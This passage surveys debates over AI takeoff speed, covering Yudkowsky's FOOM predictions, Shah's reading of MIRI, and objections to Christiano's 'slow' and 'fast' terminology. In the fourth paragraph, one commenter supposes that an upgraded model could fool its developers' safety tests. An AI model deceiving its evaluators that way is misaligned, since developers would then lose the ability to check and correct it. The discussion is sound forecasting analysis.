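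Shah then recalled that in 2018 or 2019 he used to say that Christiano's definition of "fast" takeoff seemed totally different from the one in earlier writing. He had found it completely implausible that a "seed AI" would improve itself in days or months, before anything remotely comparable existed. People now told him that MIRI had never actually predicted this, and that its model only did not rule it out. He wasn't sure whether that was true. But he had spent a lot of time reading MIRI's work, and he would have predicted badly if he had trusted his understanding of it.

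A commenter defended Yudkowsky by citing his 2008 paper *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in which he left the speed of takeoff open and stressed that people should be able to handle the fastest plausible cases. But in his debate with Hanson, which began the same year, Yudkowsky said a fast, local increase in capability was likely, and defined "fast" as "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). MIRI's predecessor had also taken the idea seriously enough to ask for money on its website in 2006 to build a self-improving AI.

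So he was predicting a takeoff lasting hours or weeks, not just allowing for one. His argument didn't depend on this prediction, though, since he also wrote in the debate that a two-year foom would be enough. Later estimates from him and from MIRI allowed for a takeoff lasting years.

Yudkowsky's 2008 prediction has not failed outright, because no AI has yet improved itself without human help and he did not say when the increase would begin. But the scenario Shah took from MIRI's writing, in which no useful and fairly general AI comes before that increase, now looks less plausible.

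The 2026 reviewer noted that the sharp gain Yudkowsky expected had not arrived, although developers already used AI heavily in their own research. Readers of the review disagreed about how much this matters. One commenter wasn't surprised, because the research still depended on people and the models couldn't reliably judge their own work over long periods. Another argued, much as Yudkowsky had in 2021, that danger can rise sharply even if ability doesn't, because an ordinary upgrade may produce the first model that can fool its developers' tests.

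### The trouble with "slow"

Readers objected to Christiano's terminology almost immediately. In 2018 one told him that "slow takeoff" suggests science fiction in which human-level robots have been walking around for decades. But Christiano was describing a few years of upheaval. Raemon repeated the objection in 2024, complaining that the term misleads people.

His proposed replacements, "smooth" and "sharp", did not satisfy everyone. One commenter cared most about the time between the first AI that could transform the world and an AI far beyond human ability. If the first took 3 × 10^33 operations to train and the second took 10^34, about three times as many, developers who were quickly increasing their computing power might build them a year apart. The takeoff would then be short even though progress was smooth.

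The same commenter thought that if AGI came soon and AIs mainly improved software, world growth might not reach 25 percent a year until AI was already far beyond human ability. That takeoff would probably count as fast by Christiano's test, even without a jump in the technology. So two people who agree about how AI will improve can get different results from his test if they disagree about how quickly businesses will use it.

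One commenter suggested measuring AI's progress relative to people's. Humans may learn from AIs and use them to understand newer ones, so a takeoff that looks impossibly fast from 2024 might be manageable for the people living through it. Another commenter preferred "short" and "long" takeoff, but others thought these sounded too much like "short timelines" and "long timelines", which refer to how soon AGI will arrive.

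In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen would prefer that AI safety arguments rely less on the terms "fast" and "slow". He finds the terms very unclear and thinks people would argue more productively if they first explained how they each pictured the situation.
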